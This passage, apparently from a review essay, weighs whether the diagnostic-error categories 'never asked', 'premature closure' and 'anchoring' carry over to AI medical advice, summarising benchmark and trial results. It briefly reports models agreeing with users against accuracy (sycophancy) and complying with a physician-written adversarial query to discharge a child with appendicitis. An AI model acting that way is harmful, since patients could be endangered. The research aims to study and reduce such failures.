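Claude found errors in 89 of the texts, or 8.8 percent. The paper names search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring as the most common types. It is inconsistent about the labels, since it also calls anchoring the most frequent bias although its own scheme lists search satisficing as a bias too. Claude did not look for incomplete work-ups or missed findings, because the test measured those elsewhere, so the count leaves out much of what a failure to ask would look like.

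The published examples are mixed. An 81-year-old man had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells, and had developed a second bone marrow disease. MiniMax M2.5 diagnosed the myeloma but missed the other disease. Claude labelled this as search satisficing, which means stopping the search because an answer seems good enough. But Claude also noted that the model had been unable to get the bone marrow results, genetic results or treatment history for two rounds, so the label does not fit.

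GLM 4.7's reasoning about the same man fits the label better. It listed the treatment history among the things it still needed, then decided that it should "probably just" give its answer. The clearest of the three examples is GPT-OSS 20B's treatment of a 32-year-old woman with lymphoma. The model wrote that it needed to request a genetic test, but assumed a normal result without requesting it. The real result would have shown a more aggressive lymphoma that calls for stronger treatment. Claude labelled this premature closure, but the model could also have got the result by asking.

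### Systems built to ask

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, presented in *Science* in October 2026, also has to gather its own facts. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, one language model plays all five doctors on a panel. One doctor ranks the three most likely diagnoses and revises the list as results arrive. Another picks up to three tests per turn, preferring those that would distinguish between these diagnoses. The others argue against the leading diagnosis, track costs and check the work. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis about 83 percent of the time. Doctors who could consult reference material were right about 36 percent of the time.

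Counting a system's requests does not show whether it asked for the right information, as one of these cases illustrates. A patient had suffered falls and weak legs for months, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disease, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with hardly any fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

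IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) adds that much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. The comparison also left out specialists, who would normally handle such cases. Microsoft's earlier report, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), gave an accuracy of up to 85 percent on cases from the same journal. That was more than four times the doctors' rate, compared with a little over twice in the new study, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the comparison group.

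EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO did almost as well on more ordinary emergency cases, at 80 percent, but notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. The journal publishes its cases, so some may have been in the models' training data, whereas the OncoRounds cases were new. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that language models cannot conduct a search for information. It is weaker evidence about how they would perform with the public, because a case file contains a clear answer to every question and a patient may not give one.

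Google tested its SymptomAI chatbot on people with symptoms of their own. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) cite older estimates that the medical history alone is enough for 75 to 80 percent of diagnoses, which matters because a chatbot cannot examine anyone. They recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot. The base version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was told only to keep to health topics, so the user led the conversation. Two versions worked from the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptom began and how severe it is. The other two chose their own questions but had to keep the conversation going for several turns.

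The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one that the participant reported from a doctor. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the base version, on average by more than a quarter. The standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Conducting an interview seems to have mattered more than the choice of questions. The standard questions include what brings the symptom on, which the man with angina needed to be asked.

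Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and clinicians assessed 517 of those cases. The answer counted as correct was the diagnosis the participant said the doctor had made. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also well behind current models, which may ask more questions without being told to. But participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so the difference between them is better evidence about the effect of asking questions than the correlation in OncoRounds.

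### What people leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an Oxford trial of how well members of the public can use a language model's medical knowledge. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

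When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

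In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases, or about 69 percent on average. The fall from 95 to 69 percent happened before the model made its suggestion, and missing information must be part of the reason. The fall from 69 to about 34 percent happened afterwards, when people did not put the relevant suggestion in their final answer. More than half of the loss was therefore not caused by users leaving out information. Choosing the right suggestion was not easy, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34 percent of those were right.

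Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. Under the rule about ordinary questions, some of the remaining omissions count as the models' failures, because the models could have asked. Missing information was not the only problem. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

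The participants were not ill and had the full scenario in front of them. They left facts out because they did not see that these mattered or did not bother to type them. People with real symptoms may take more trouble, but they have no written summary to copy from. Using a language model to play the patient did not reproduce the problem. The models giving advice scored better with simulated patients, and those scores were only weakly related to their scores with real people.

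All three models are now several generations old. SymptomAI is more recent and dealt with real complaints, but it also got its worst results when the user led the conversation. The two studies suggest that people often do not know which facts to give a model, and that many will supply them if asked.

### Facts the model had and did not use

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories from December 2022 to February 2026. They found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), and each conversation took the score of its worst reply. About one conversation in five scored 3 or below, which the study counted as high-risk.

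In some cases the decisive fact was in the conversation. One user asked about chest pain that came on with exertion, a detail the man with angina had left out, but ChatGPT still listed only harmless causes. Another had severe anaemia, with a haemoglobin level of 6.6, and received advice about diet and exercise.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, then used each user's earlier conversations to compile a profile of lasting facts, such as illnesses, habits, money and family life. The judge scored the same replies again with this profile, judging whether they were safe for that particular person. Only 5,657 of the 15,555 conversations had earlier disclosures to use. Among these, the high-risk share rose from 29.3 to 44.9 percent, and the increase in each country was between 13 and 17 points. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed acceptable were now rated high-risk.

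The share of high-risk conversations changed most for fitness advice. Depending on the country, it was 28 to 38 percent without the profile and 55 to 68 percent with it. ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting to a user whose past surgery on the small intestine meant that lifting could cause a hernia. It had also encouraged a user to become closer to a relative who had abused them in childhood. In Weiner's terms, the surgery is a medical fact and the abuse is a contextual one, so contextual error explains only part of the increase.

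The judge's instructions may explain another part of the drop in scores. For the second scoring, the judge had to go through the user's vulnerabilities one by one and could take a point off the overall score if the user was highly vulnerable. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the separate ratings for the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards all moved towards greater risk, although their wording was the same both times. This is reasonable, but the judge still made those ratings just after listing the user's vulnerabilities. A stricter check would give the judge an unrelated user's profile and see whether the scores fell as far. No clinician scored the conversations, and nobody knows how many of these users came to harm.

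It is also uncertain how often ChatGPT had the earlier facts. In December 2022, it could not use information from earlier conversations. The study does not separate the conversations in which it could from those in which it could not. In the latter, ChatGPT had no information about the user's surgery, and the failure was in not asking about past operations.

Newer versions were not safer in these data. Without the profiles, the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Among 240 users who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the share was 19.0 percent with GPT-5 and 27.8 percent with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria, but the number of conversations was small. People may have asked the later models different questions, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that the risk did not decline.

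### Verdicts

The "never asked for" category partly carries over to AI advice. Anyone with the transcript and a list of the facts the case requires can define it without guessing what the model was thinking. It also passes the test of controlled change, if changing the model's instructions counts as well as changing the case. With random assignment, SymptomAI showed that a chatbot instructed to interview people gets better results. The agreement test remains open because none of these studies had two raters independently mark which questions were missing. Whether the category passes the remedy test depends on whether structured questioning also helps doctors.

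Present evidence does not show that search satisficing explains why models fail to ask for missing information. It could be defined from a log of a model's requests, but a single AI labeller whose labels do not always match their definition cannot establish that it occurs. An experiment could give a model two versions of an OncoRounds case that require the same facts to settle, one of them with an early detail that suggests an obvious diagnosis. If the model requested fewer of those facts in the version with the early detail, search satisficing would be a fair name for the failure.

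"Never told" applies only partly to AI advice, and the evidence for it is weaker. Researchers can identify what a user left out when a trial uses written scenarios, but usually not in an ordinary chat. The Oxford trial comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same models named relevant conditions less often when people relayed the scenario than when the models received it whole. But the direct test also asked the models outright to name the conditions. Many of the omissions might also have disappeared after one more question, so the category describes a failure of the conversation more than of the model.

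"Never used" also carries over in part, provided that the fact was in the text the model received. It passes the agreement test because Kenaston and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on a set of labels that included ignored information. The donated conversations don't show that it passes the test of controlled change, because the researchers varied the information given to the judge, not to ChatGPT. Weiner's method would suit models well. A user could mention in passing that they had lost their insurance in some conversations and leave it out of others, and researchers could count how often the model still recommended the drug that the user could no longer afford.

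## Premature closure, or answering before the evidence allows it

A chatbot that lacks a fact it needs can answer anyway, ask for the fact, abstain, or escalate (tell the person to get urgent care). Premature closure is answering when one of the other three would have been better. Braitsch and colleagues give an example from OncoRounds, in which Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests and missed an acute leukaemia.

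Acting before a diagnosis is certain can be reasonable, though. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a 44-year-old man with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy showed vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), and his doctors treated him for that. Newman-Toker considers this reasonable, because untreated vasculitis can cause a stroke. The error came afterwards, when the doctors gradually began to treat the provisional diagnosis as definite, both in their notes and in their thinking, although repeated scans showed the masses growing. The man had felt better on steroids, which seemed to confirm vasculitis, but steroids also relieve the swelling around a tumour. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Newman-Toker suggests that doctors write a level of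 certainty next to every diagnosis, so that they don't come to treat a possible diagnosis as certain without noticing.

Whether an answer is premature therefore depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much time, money or risk finding out more would involve.

### When to answer, ask or escalate

Call the loss from a missed emergency L, the cost of a needless emergency visit C, and the probability of an emergency p. Reassuring the person costs pL on average, and escalating costs (1 − p)C. Escalating is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

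p > C/(C + L)

If L is 100 and C is 2 for the man with burning chest discomfort, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2 percent. If 5 percent of the men who write such a message have a heart problem that needs urgent care, the risk is above the threshold, and a chatbot that had to decide at once should escalate. All these numbers are invented.

But it can also ask whether the discomfort comes on with exertion. Among 1,000 such men, 50 have an emergency. Suppose 300 of the men answer yes, and 45 of those have an emergency (15 percent). The other 5 emergencies are then among the 700 who answer no (about 0.7 percent). Only the men who answer yes have a risk above the threshold.

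| What the chatbot does | Losses among 1,000 men | Average per man |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests an antacid to everyone | 50 missed emergencies × 100 | 5.00 |
| Escalates everyone | 950 needless visits × 2 | 1.90 |
| Asks, then escalates those who say yes | 255 needless visits × 2, plus 5 missed emergencies × 100 | 1.01, plus the cost of asking |

Asking is the best choice as long as its downside is less than 0.89. Most of that downside is probably the risk that the man closes the chat without replying. If every man who left the chat went home and took an antacid, asking would stop being the best choice once about 22 percent left.

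A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the advice. If the man had also been sweating, with pain spreading down his arm, the probability of an emergency might stay above 2 percent even after he answered no. The question would then only delay him, so a good reply to an obvious emergency may contain no questions. Abstaining can also do harm, depending on what the person does next. If the man takes "I can't advise on chest pain" as a reason to stay at home, that reply is little better than suggesting an antacid.

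### How often models answer when they should not

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 on three kinds of material. Newer models have since surpassed these five.

The first test used 990 multiple-choice questions, 500 from a set based on US licensing exams (MedQA) and 490 from African medical schools (AfriMed-QA). Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from half of the questions, so that only four wrong ones remained, and kept the other half unchanged. They let the models abstain but did not tell them which questions had changed. They counted any answer to a changed question as premature closure.

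Handler and colleagues also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The physicians had marked 181 as vague but low-risk and 180 as vague and possibly urgent. In another 250, the user had given enough information, and the last 250 needed a cautious answer. Finally, they used 191 adversarial queries that physicians had written to push models into unsafe answers.

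Every model was tested on the material twice, the second time with a safety prompt added to its instructions. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident, and added that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". For conversations, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked the information for safe, specific advice. The table gives the percentage of premature answers without and with the safety prompt.

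| Model | HealthBench | Adversarial queries | AfriMed-QA, right option removed | MedQA, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 | 68 → 47 | 64 → 42 |
| Grok 3 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 | 73 → 34 | 75 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 | 82 → 66 | 81 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 | 53 → 45 | 55 → 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 | 74 → 48 | 78 → 53 |

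The safety prompt helped every model on every test, with little downside for most of them. On the intact exam questions, four of the models lost an average of one percentage point of accuracy. Grok 3 improved most on the changed questions but became noticeably less accurate on the intact ones, so some of its improvement came from indiscriminate caution. When users had given enough information, the models asked for more or escalated in 3.5 percent of conversations on average, with or without the prompt. Even with the prompt, the models still answered about half of the questions that had no right option.

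In HealthBench, the models closed prematurely on 73 to 96 percent of vague low-risk questions, compared with 5 to 36 percent of vague urgent ones. By a rough calculation from the averages, the low-risk group made up a fifth of the conversations but more than half of the failures. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing context when a question looks harmless.

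### What these tests measure

Removing the correct option leaves the information about the patient unchanged, so a doctor could still work out the diagnosis and object that it wasn't on the list. A model that picks one of the four options has either failed to detect that the correct answer is missing, or detected it and chosen the least bad option, as exam candidates learn to do. That is a real weakness, but it isn't a decision made on too little evidence.

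Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, came closer to the clinical problem by removing facts about the patient. An AI model identified and deleted the details needed for the right answer, and the researchers then added an option to abstain. Human annotators checked a sample of the questions and judged abstaining to be right in 78 percent of them. The model being tested abstained in only 13 percent of those cases. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 49 questions, and the models tested were older ones such as GPT-4.1. Across the whole test, adding the option to abstain lowered the models' certainty more than deleting the facts did. The models seem to have reacted more to the format of the question than to the missing information.

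If the published example is typical, the adversarial queries mostly test whether a model follows unsafe instructions, rather than whether it answers too early. In that example, the query described a five-year-old with fever, nausea, pain in the lower right abdomen and three positive signs of appendicitis. It then told the model to write discharge notes, with oral antibiotics and a check-up in the morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The query gave ample evidence of appendicitis, and some replies even named it as the most likely diagnosis.

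That leaves the vague HealthBench questions as the best match for the clinical meaning, but the contrast between low-risk and urgent ones is flawed because Handler and colleagues used a different rule for each group. They counted a reply to a low-risk question as premature if it answered directly without seeking clarification, and a reply to an urgent question as premature if it gave advice without suitable escalation. A model that never asked anything and ended every reply by sending the user to a doctor at once would fail nearly all the low-risk questions and pass nearly all the urgent ones without recognizing any danger. So part of the contrast may reflect how seldom the models ask questions. The instructions also discouraged questions by calling for a "clear, direct" response, and the safety prompt for conversations did not include an instruction to ask any.

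General advice in reply to a vague, low-risk question is also probably not always an error. If the worst outcome has a loss of 5 and a probability of 2 percent, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, and few clarifying questions would burden the user so little. A general answer also need not commit to one explanation. When someone asked about recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave interim advice and recommended a follow-up, which is hardly closure in the clinical sense. A reply can also replace a clarifying question by stating a condition, such as "if this comes on when you climb stairs, see a doctor today". However, the physicians had judged that these questions needed more context, and Grok 3's reply about the tremors met few of their criteria, scoring 0.08. With the safety prompt, its reply put the visit to a doctor first, explained when to seek emergency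 care, and scored 0.75.

Handler and colleagues did not have doctors answer the same questions, so their percentages do not show whether models close too early more often than people do. Other results suggest that doctors would have failed many of these cases too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians' replies scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, the set that contains the adversarial queries. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a separate comparison, which the company ran on its own product. A panel of physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model, failed less often than older models or physicians to seek needed context. The doctors also had to write a single reply, whereas in a consulting room they could have asked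 a question and had an immediate answer.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided which of the open-ended replies were premature. Both were also among the models tested, and the main results use GPT-5.4's judgements, which placed GPT-5.4 itself first on HealthBench. Favouritism can't fully explain the results, because the same judge rated Claude Opus 4.7 best on the adversarial queries. The two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.685, higher than the human coders of the DEER taxonomy achieved. But two language models may share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that clinicians would agree with them. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because they need no judge.

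### When the evidence arrives piece by piece

A more direct way to test for premature closure is to reveal a case gradually and see when the model commits to an answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the models saw the question and its answer options at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information. In the other, they saw the question only after the last piece.

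When the question came first, more than 55 percent of first answers arrived within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered before seeing any clinical information 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered after an average of 6.5 turns, with 90.1 percent accuracy, against 96.5 percent when it received everything at once. Med42-70B's accuracy fell from 90.7 to 40.7 percent. Holding the question back until the end restored most of the lost accuracy, so the models could generally use the evidence when the question came last.

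When laboratory results came early, GPT-5 mini gave its first answer immediately afterwards in 75 percent of cases. This isn't always a mistake, because a laboratory result can settle a diagnosis, and answering early did less damage for diseases whose diagnosis depends heavily on such results. Fewer than a fifth of the answers in the first two turns were wrong. Fang and colleagues did not mark the point at which each case contained enough evidence, so the correct early answers may include both justified answers and lucky guesses.

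Feng, Lu and colleagues did mark that point in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026). Their 1,050 cases come from published case reports and have about 26 findings each. After every finding, the model either waits or picks one of ten diagnoses, which ends the case. Three AI models independently marked the earliest finding that ruled out all but one diagnosis, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. People with medical training checked part of the set.

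All nine models in the main test had poor timing. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99 percent of cases. Larger and newer models did so less, down to 25 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but they often kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient. Turning on thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it replies, made early answers much more common. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers rose from 37 to 94 percent, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73 to 37 percent. When Feng and colleagues blocked every early answer until the point marked as having enough evidence, accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. This shows how much accuracy the models lost by answering early, but it can't be done in practice because no one marks that point in advance for a real patient.

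Feng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately and found that it more often made the opposite error, answering early in 11 percent of cases and never answering in 60 percent. It was one of the three models that had marked where the evidence became sufficient, so it could evidently recognise that point when asked to find it, but it often did not act on it during the test.

This test defines "too early" strictly. Waiting is not penalized until the findings run out, so the best policy is to hold off until only one diagnosis remains. Newman-Toker's vasculitis patient could not have waited that long for treatment, and a model with a perfect score on this test might be too slow in an emergency department.

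In *TeleMedBench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models from 12 families, including Claude Opus 5, in full online consultations with simulated patients. Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Zhu and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because those models also wrote longer replies, which leave more room for mistakes.

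### Misplaced confidence or a poor policy

A model can settle on an answer too early for two reasons, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues proposed separating in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026). They start with calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right.

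In the chest discomfort case, the true probability of an emergency was 5 percent and the threshold for escalating was about 2 percent. A model that estimates the probability at 1 percent will recommend an antacid, which would be the right advice if the estimate were correct. Hu and colleagues call this misplaced confidence semantic miscalibration. Another model may correctly estimate 5 percent and still recommend the antacid, because its training favours giving people an answer. Hu and colleagues use the term metacognitive miscalibration for a failure to recognise when asking or abstaining would be better. The two failures can occur together or separately, and they need different repairs, because improving a model's probability estimates will not help if its advice doesn't depend on them.

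Hu and colleagues suggest telling them apart with pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without. For each case, researchers would record the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks or abstains. Handler and colleagues already asked for a confidence score with every answer in their multiple-choice prompt, so their design would need little change.

The results from Feng and colleagues allow a first attempt at distinguishing a poor policy for when to answer from misplaced confidence. At various points they copied the conversation, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability it gave each diagnosis. In the cases still running when the evidence had just become sufficient, the right diagnosis had an average probability of 70 to 86 percent. Models that kept waiting therefore seem to have had a poor policy. The early answers in thinking mode look more like misplaced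 confidence. In the six Qwen models, confidence and accuracy differed by 74 to 90 points on average, and few of the answers were right. This interpretation assumes that the forced probabilities reflect what the model would act on. Hu and colleagues caution that after the later stages of a model's training, such probabilities may be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

### Does training reward early answers?

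Hu and colleagues blame part of the problem on right-or-wrong scoring. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns the same zero as abstaining, guessing always raises the expected score, even with a one-in-four chance of being right. With a penalty of w points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 50 percent for a penalty of one point. This is the escalation rule in another form, and training that never penalizes wrong answers gives a model no incentive to learn it.

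They add that models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text and become less so when developers train them further, on human preferences or with right-or-wrong rewards. Simply teaching a model to admit ignorance may make it withhold things it knows. The effect of thinking mode fits this account, since developers commonly build such modes with right-or-wrong rewards, but Feng and colleagues did not test the cause. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one model, penalizing wrong answers in only one, and comparing how often each asks for a missing fact.

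Handler and colleagues instead suggest that the contrast in their results arises because signs of urgency are more prominent in the training data than signs of missing context. If their scoring rules produce part of the contrast, less of it is left to explain.

### Verdict

Premature closure partly carries over to AI advice. It passes the definition test because a reader can recognise it from the reply and the available facts. It also passes the test of controlled change, since switching on thinking mode made early answers far more common in the same cases. It passes the agreement test more narrowly, based on the human annotators of GPT-4's cancer answers, whose labels included premature closure, and not on the two AI judges.

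It is still an open question whether remedies for premature closure in doctors also work for AI models, but one result bears on it. Newman-Toker recommends a diagnostic time-out, in which the doctor stops before acting and asks why the problem could not be something else. Feng and colleagues built a similar review, in which a second call to the model checks each proposed diagnosis for missing information, and a reference work on the findings that distinguish similar diseases. In a trial on 200 cases, Qwen3.8-27B answered early in 52.5 percent of cases with neither aid, 47 percent with the review alone, 19.5 percent with the reference work alone and 15 percent with both. Three other models showed the same pattern, which fits Schmidt and Mamede's view that doctors need to know the findings that distinguish similar diseases. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, for which the review prevented more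 early answers than the reference work did.

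## Anchoring on early information or on the user's own view

A model is anchoring if it commits to a diagnosis too early and then fails to change it when new facts arrive. Researchers also use "anchoring" for two other failures.

The man with the burning chest discomfort could encounter all three failures. A chatbot might suggest reflux after his first message and stick to it when he later mentions the stairs. This is an order effect, in which early information gets too much weight. He might instead mention a stomach ulcer he had last year, a salient distracting finding that could lead the chatbot to focus on his stomach no matter when he brings it up. Or he might say he is sure it's only heartburn, and the chatbot might agree. AI researchers call this last failure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

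Anchoring originally had a narrower meaning than any of these. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described how a starting value pulls later estimates towards it, even if it is an arbitrary number. An old ulcer or a patient's opinion, unlike an arbitrary number, may bear on the diagnosis, so it is harder to say how much influence is too much.

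### Heart failure in the triage note

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for an order effect in the records of 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Both heart failure and a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can cause breathlessness. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded a short reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1 percent of cases.

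Doctors tested for a clot in 8.8 percent of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4 percent when it didn't, after adjustment for known risk factors and differences between doctors. When the note mentioned heart failure, the doctors who did test also took about 15 minutes longer to do so. Yet roughly 1 percent of patients in each group turned out to have a clot within 30 days. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note may have made doctors less likely to consider a clot and delayed the diagnosis.

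The evidence for less testing is much stronger than the evidence for delayed diagnosis. The note mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, and emergency doctors diagnosed a clot in 0.05 percent of these, or about two patients. At the rate in the other group, they would have diagnosed ten or eleven.

A patient who blames heart failure when talking to the nurse will probably do the same with the doctor, so Ly and colleagues also cannot rule out that the doctors were responding to the patient rather than the note. If they were, the study is evidence about the effect of the patient's own view, not the order in which the doctors received information. Replying to two critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

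### Emergency triage, a few turns at a time

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since surpassed. The models rated how urgently emergency patients needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, using the rules of a standard US triage scale. The researchers used language models to turn 425 hospital records into nurse-patient conversations, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model gave its first rating after the opening four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's reason for coming), and then rated the patient again after each further quarter of the conversation, for five ratings in total.

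The agreement score is a quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each wrong rating by the square of its distance from the correct level. Rating a level 1 patient as 2 costs 1 point, and rating the same patient as 5 costs 16. The score is

1 − (total penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and a rater who gave every patient a 3 would score 0. For example, if 100 patients and a nurse's ratings of them are both spread evenly over the five levels, chance alone would produce a penalty of about 400. If the nurse is one level off for half of the patients, the penalty is 50 and the score is 1 − 50/400, or about 0.88.

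The table shows the models' scores on the 425 simulated conversations. The last two columns show how much the final score changed when the researchers moved the opening turns to the end or removed them.

| Model | Complete hospital record | Opening four turns | Whole conversation | Opening moved to end | Opening removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
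| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

No model clearly improved after the first four turns, and the two Qwen models got worse. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. But if the models gave too much weight to whatever came first, moving the opening to the end should have changed the final scores, and it hardly did. Shuffling the turns made no clear difference either, though individual ratings could have changed without affecting the scores. The models did about as well with the later turns alone as with the whole conversation, so the main problem seems to be that they fail to combine the opening with the later turns.

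When asked directly, all six models could roughly reconstruct the chief complaint from the later turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also searched these turns for warning signs, and they agreed on an average of 3.8 signs per conversation for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. But this information did not improve the ratings.

Srirag and colleagues go further and argue that later evidence moves models away from the right answer. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct level. For Qwen-3.5-9B, average surprisal rose from 2.2 to 3.0 over the conversation, equivalent to the probability falling from about 11 to 5 percent. It also rose in the other three models whose probabilities the researchers could read. However, surprisal is especially high for confident mistakes, so it would also rise if a model became surer of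 its ratings without getting more of them wrong. On the simulated conversations, Gemma-4-31B had both the best agreement scores and the highest surprisal.

In another test, three clinicians and the six models could choose at each checkpoint whether to rate the patient or wait for more of the conversation. The clinicians tended to wait longer. On 50 simulated conversations they scored 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94, so the conversations contained enough information for a good rating. The best model scored 0.30. The paper calls the clinicians experts, but their experience in emergency departments ranged from three months to two years.

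The models might not do as badly with real patients. On the conversations that clinicians wrote, the models' final scores were between 0.48 and 0.63, well above those in the table, although the sample was small and the patients were different. Further turns did not clearly improve the scores there either. Privacy rules kept the researchers from using recordings of real triage. The gap between the hospital records and the conversations is also hard to interpret, because only the records were structured lists of facts.

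Srirag and colleagues tried three prompting remedies: switching on the models' thinking modes, telling them to extract the clinical facts and plan before answering, and taking a majority vote over five answers. None made later evidence more useful, and most made the scores worse. Given the whole conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.35 without a remedy and between 0.26 and 0.29 with one.

### When the model chooses what to look at

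The triage models read conversations that someone else had conducted. Order seems to matter more when a model chooses what to ask or read next. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of ten models that had to choose between candidate answers. Every model saw a page of search results, and the researchers changed only whether a document supporting the right or the wrong answer came first. The order had a detectable effect, of 7.6 to 66 percentage points, in nine of the ten models when they had to open the documents themselves, but in only one when the researchers supplied all the documents in full. The two conditions also differed in how much evidence the models saw, so the comparison is only suggestive.

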